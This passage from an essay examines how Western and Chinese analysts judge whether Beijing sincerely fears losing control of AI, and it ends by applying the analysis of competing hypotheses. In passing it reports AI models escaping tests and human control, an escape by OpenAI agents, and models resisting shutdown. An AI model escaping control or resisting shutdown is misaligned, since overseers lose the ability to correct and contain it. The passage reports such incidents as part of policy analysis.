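| Zeng Yi, 2023–24 | Open letters and an interview | Yes |
| Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, 2026 | Panel with Senator Bernie Sanders | Zeng's do |
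| Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, 2025 | China-US Focus, a website | Unclear, "existential risks" |

Six of the items, half the total, concern loss of control, but they come from only four people, and three are Zeng's. Two of the seven official statements concern loss of control. Zhang's is the more surprising, because he told the Security Council in July 2023, over a year before TC260 published its first framework, that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

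A bigger weakness is that nearly all twelve statements were aimed at least partly at foreigners, and none comes from an instruction to Chinese officials. MIRI's memo presents them as signs of a desire to coordinate, which is fair for most of them, but a reader would be wrong to take all twelve as evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI.

Later events support the memo on one point. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* is aimed at Party members, so the article is better evidence of sincere concern than a speech at Davos, though it may express only the journal's view.

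The memo's optimism about coordination has less support. *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to one at the September summit.

### Drexel and Kelley's warning

Drexel and Kelley (2023), in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* in *Foreign Affairs*, gave almost the opposite picture of China. They set aside fears of superintelligence and focused on accidents. They wrote that Beijing suppresses news of disasters, so the public can't demand reform and officials don't learn, a pattern they called "disaster amnesia". Officials also hide bad news from their superiors, as they did for about four months during the SARS outbreak that began in 2002. Drexel and Kelley added that China was in a hurry to overtake the United States. In a 2022 survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits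 outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans.

Some of this has held up. When TC260 listed models that had broken out of tests, it left out the Chinese model that had done so a month earlier, as one would expect of officials who dislike publicising failures at home. Safety reporting was also poor for years. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, only 3.6 per cent of which came with a safety report from the developer.

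But the Chinese government's attitude to technological danger was less fixed than Drexel and Kelley assumed. The regulator's website later carried an expert commentary on a possible "AI breaking loose", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Thorbecke reports that Tencent has published an 81-page safety document with outside evaluations, and that DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. The most serious known escape involved agents at OpenAI, an American company, which shows that openness to bad news is not enough to prevent an accident. It doesn't refute the argument about cover-ups, since OpenAI had more capable agents to lose control of, and Drexel and Kelley did say that America faced a high risk of failures.

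Their conclusions suited people who wanted to hold China back. They recommended limiting the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China, and the subtitle of China-Russia Report's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* suggests that chip restrictions could make a disaster less likely. An analyst should judge the evidence about SARS on its merits, but also ask whether the same writers would have accepted equally old evidence that China was careful.

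### What *anquan* means to the party

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the clearest example of hopeful mirror imaging when he said that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Alex Colville of the China Media Project responded in 2025 by examining what Chinese regulators check. A standard issued that March lists 31 safety risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and should update it monthly. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the December 2024 pledge on AI *anquan* contributed to the standard, so they knew what *anquan* would mean in practice.

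Colville also asked three approved chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two of them named no programmes and praised the government's work instead.

Colville is still right about enforcement. Sheehan, one of the analysts he criticised, said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* in July 2026 that Chinese companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on content. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that hostile forces could use AI against China's political and ideological security.

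But evidence that a government fears dissent doesn't rule out other fears. Since Colville wrote, TC260 has twice strengthened its warnings about AI escaping control without dropping the older worries. Thorbecke argues that a party obsessed with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. The argument is plausible, but it works only if the party thinks it could lose control of its own machines. Leaders who trusted their controls could be obsessed with power and still worry little about AI.

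### A "coordinated play"

Chinese observers make the same errors about Americans. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Two days later an editorial in the state-owned China Daily described this as a "coordinated play", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. The editorial said the aims were to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

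China Daily had some evidence for the first aim, since Amodei openly asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chips for China. But he could want that and still fear runaway AI. On the day of the editorial, TC260 published a warning about self-improving AI that resembled his own. China Daily saw a scheme to help America, whereas Donald Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America.

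Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) inferred an "ulterior motive" because the executives' companies were still adding computing power and releasing new models. Western sceptics say much the same about Beijing, which warns about AI while spreading it through the economy. The inference is weak in both cases, since competitors who fear AI may race too.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that other Chinese experts said Americans who wanted to slow down AI development and Americans who refused to were both trying to contain China. If these experts expect containment to produce either position, neither position can be evidence for their theory.

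### Testing rival explanations

Jervis thought every government should have an office that reconstructs how its adversary sees the world. A single analyst can do a smaller version of this with the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method to which Heuer devotes a chapter. It works roughly as follows:

1. Write down all the serious explanations, including unwelcome ones.
2. List the evidence, along with any assumption on which the judgement depends.
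3. Take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each explanation.
4. Set aside evidence that fits them all.
5. Try to eliminate explanations instead of confirming a favourite.
6. Check whether the result depends on one or two items that could be wrong or staged.
7. Record in advance what would change the judgement.

The table applies the method to a few pieces of Chinese evidence. "Sincere" here means that Beijing fears losing control of AI and gives the danger high priority.

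| Evidence | Sincere | Feigned | Sincere but low priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi says AI must stay under human control | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Beijing rejects a slowdown tied to chip controls | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| TC260 warns that some models resist shutdown | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| *Qiushi* warns of a threat to human survival | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Binding rules mostly concern content | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
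| A state think tank researcher puts misuse first | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |

The researcher in the last row wrote in Chinese for Huanqiu in June 2026 that debate focused too much on whether models have autonomous consciousness and too little on people misusing them. Xue Lan told People's Daily the opposite, so an analyst who included only one of them would bias the table.

"Sincere but low priority" is consistent with every row of the table, partly because it is vague enough to fit almost anything. An analyst can make it testable by naming what would contradict it, such as a binding rule that delays a profitable model because it might escape. The case against "feigned" depends on two texts that seem to be meant for Chinese readers. Western analysts were discussing the *Qiushi* article within a week, and if Beijing expected that, the article fits feigning better than the table suggests.

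The labels are also less precise than probabilities. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and that *Qiushi* would publish such a warning 60 per cent of the time if Beijing were sincere, 30 per cent if it were feigning and 50 per cent if its concern were sincere but low priority. After it publishes one, the probabilities are 43, 21 and 36 per cent, so feigning is less likely but still possible.

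Trials of the method have been disappointing. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues compared intelligence analysts trained to use it with others from the same cohort who used no set method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts cut the errors by more than half. This favours asking several people with different hopes to estimate the probability that Beijing is sincere before they hear one another's answers.
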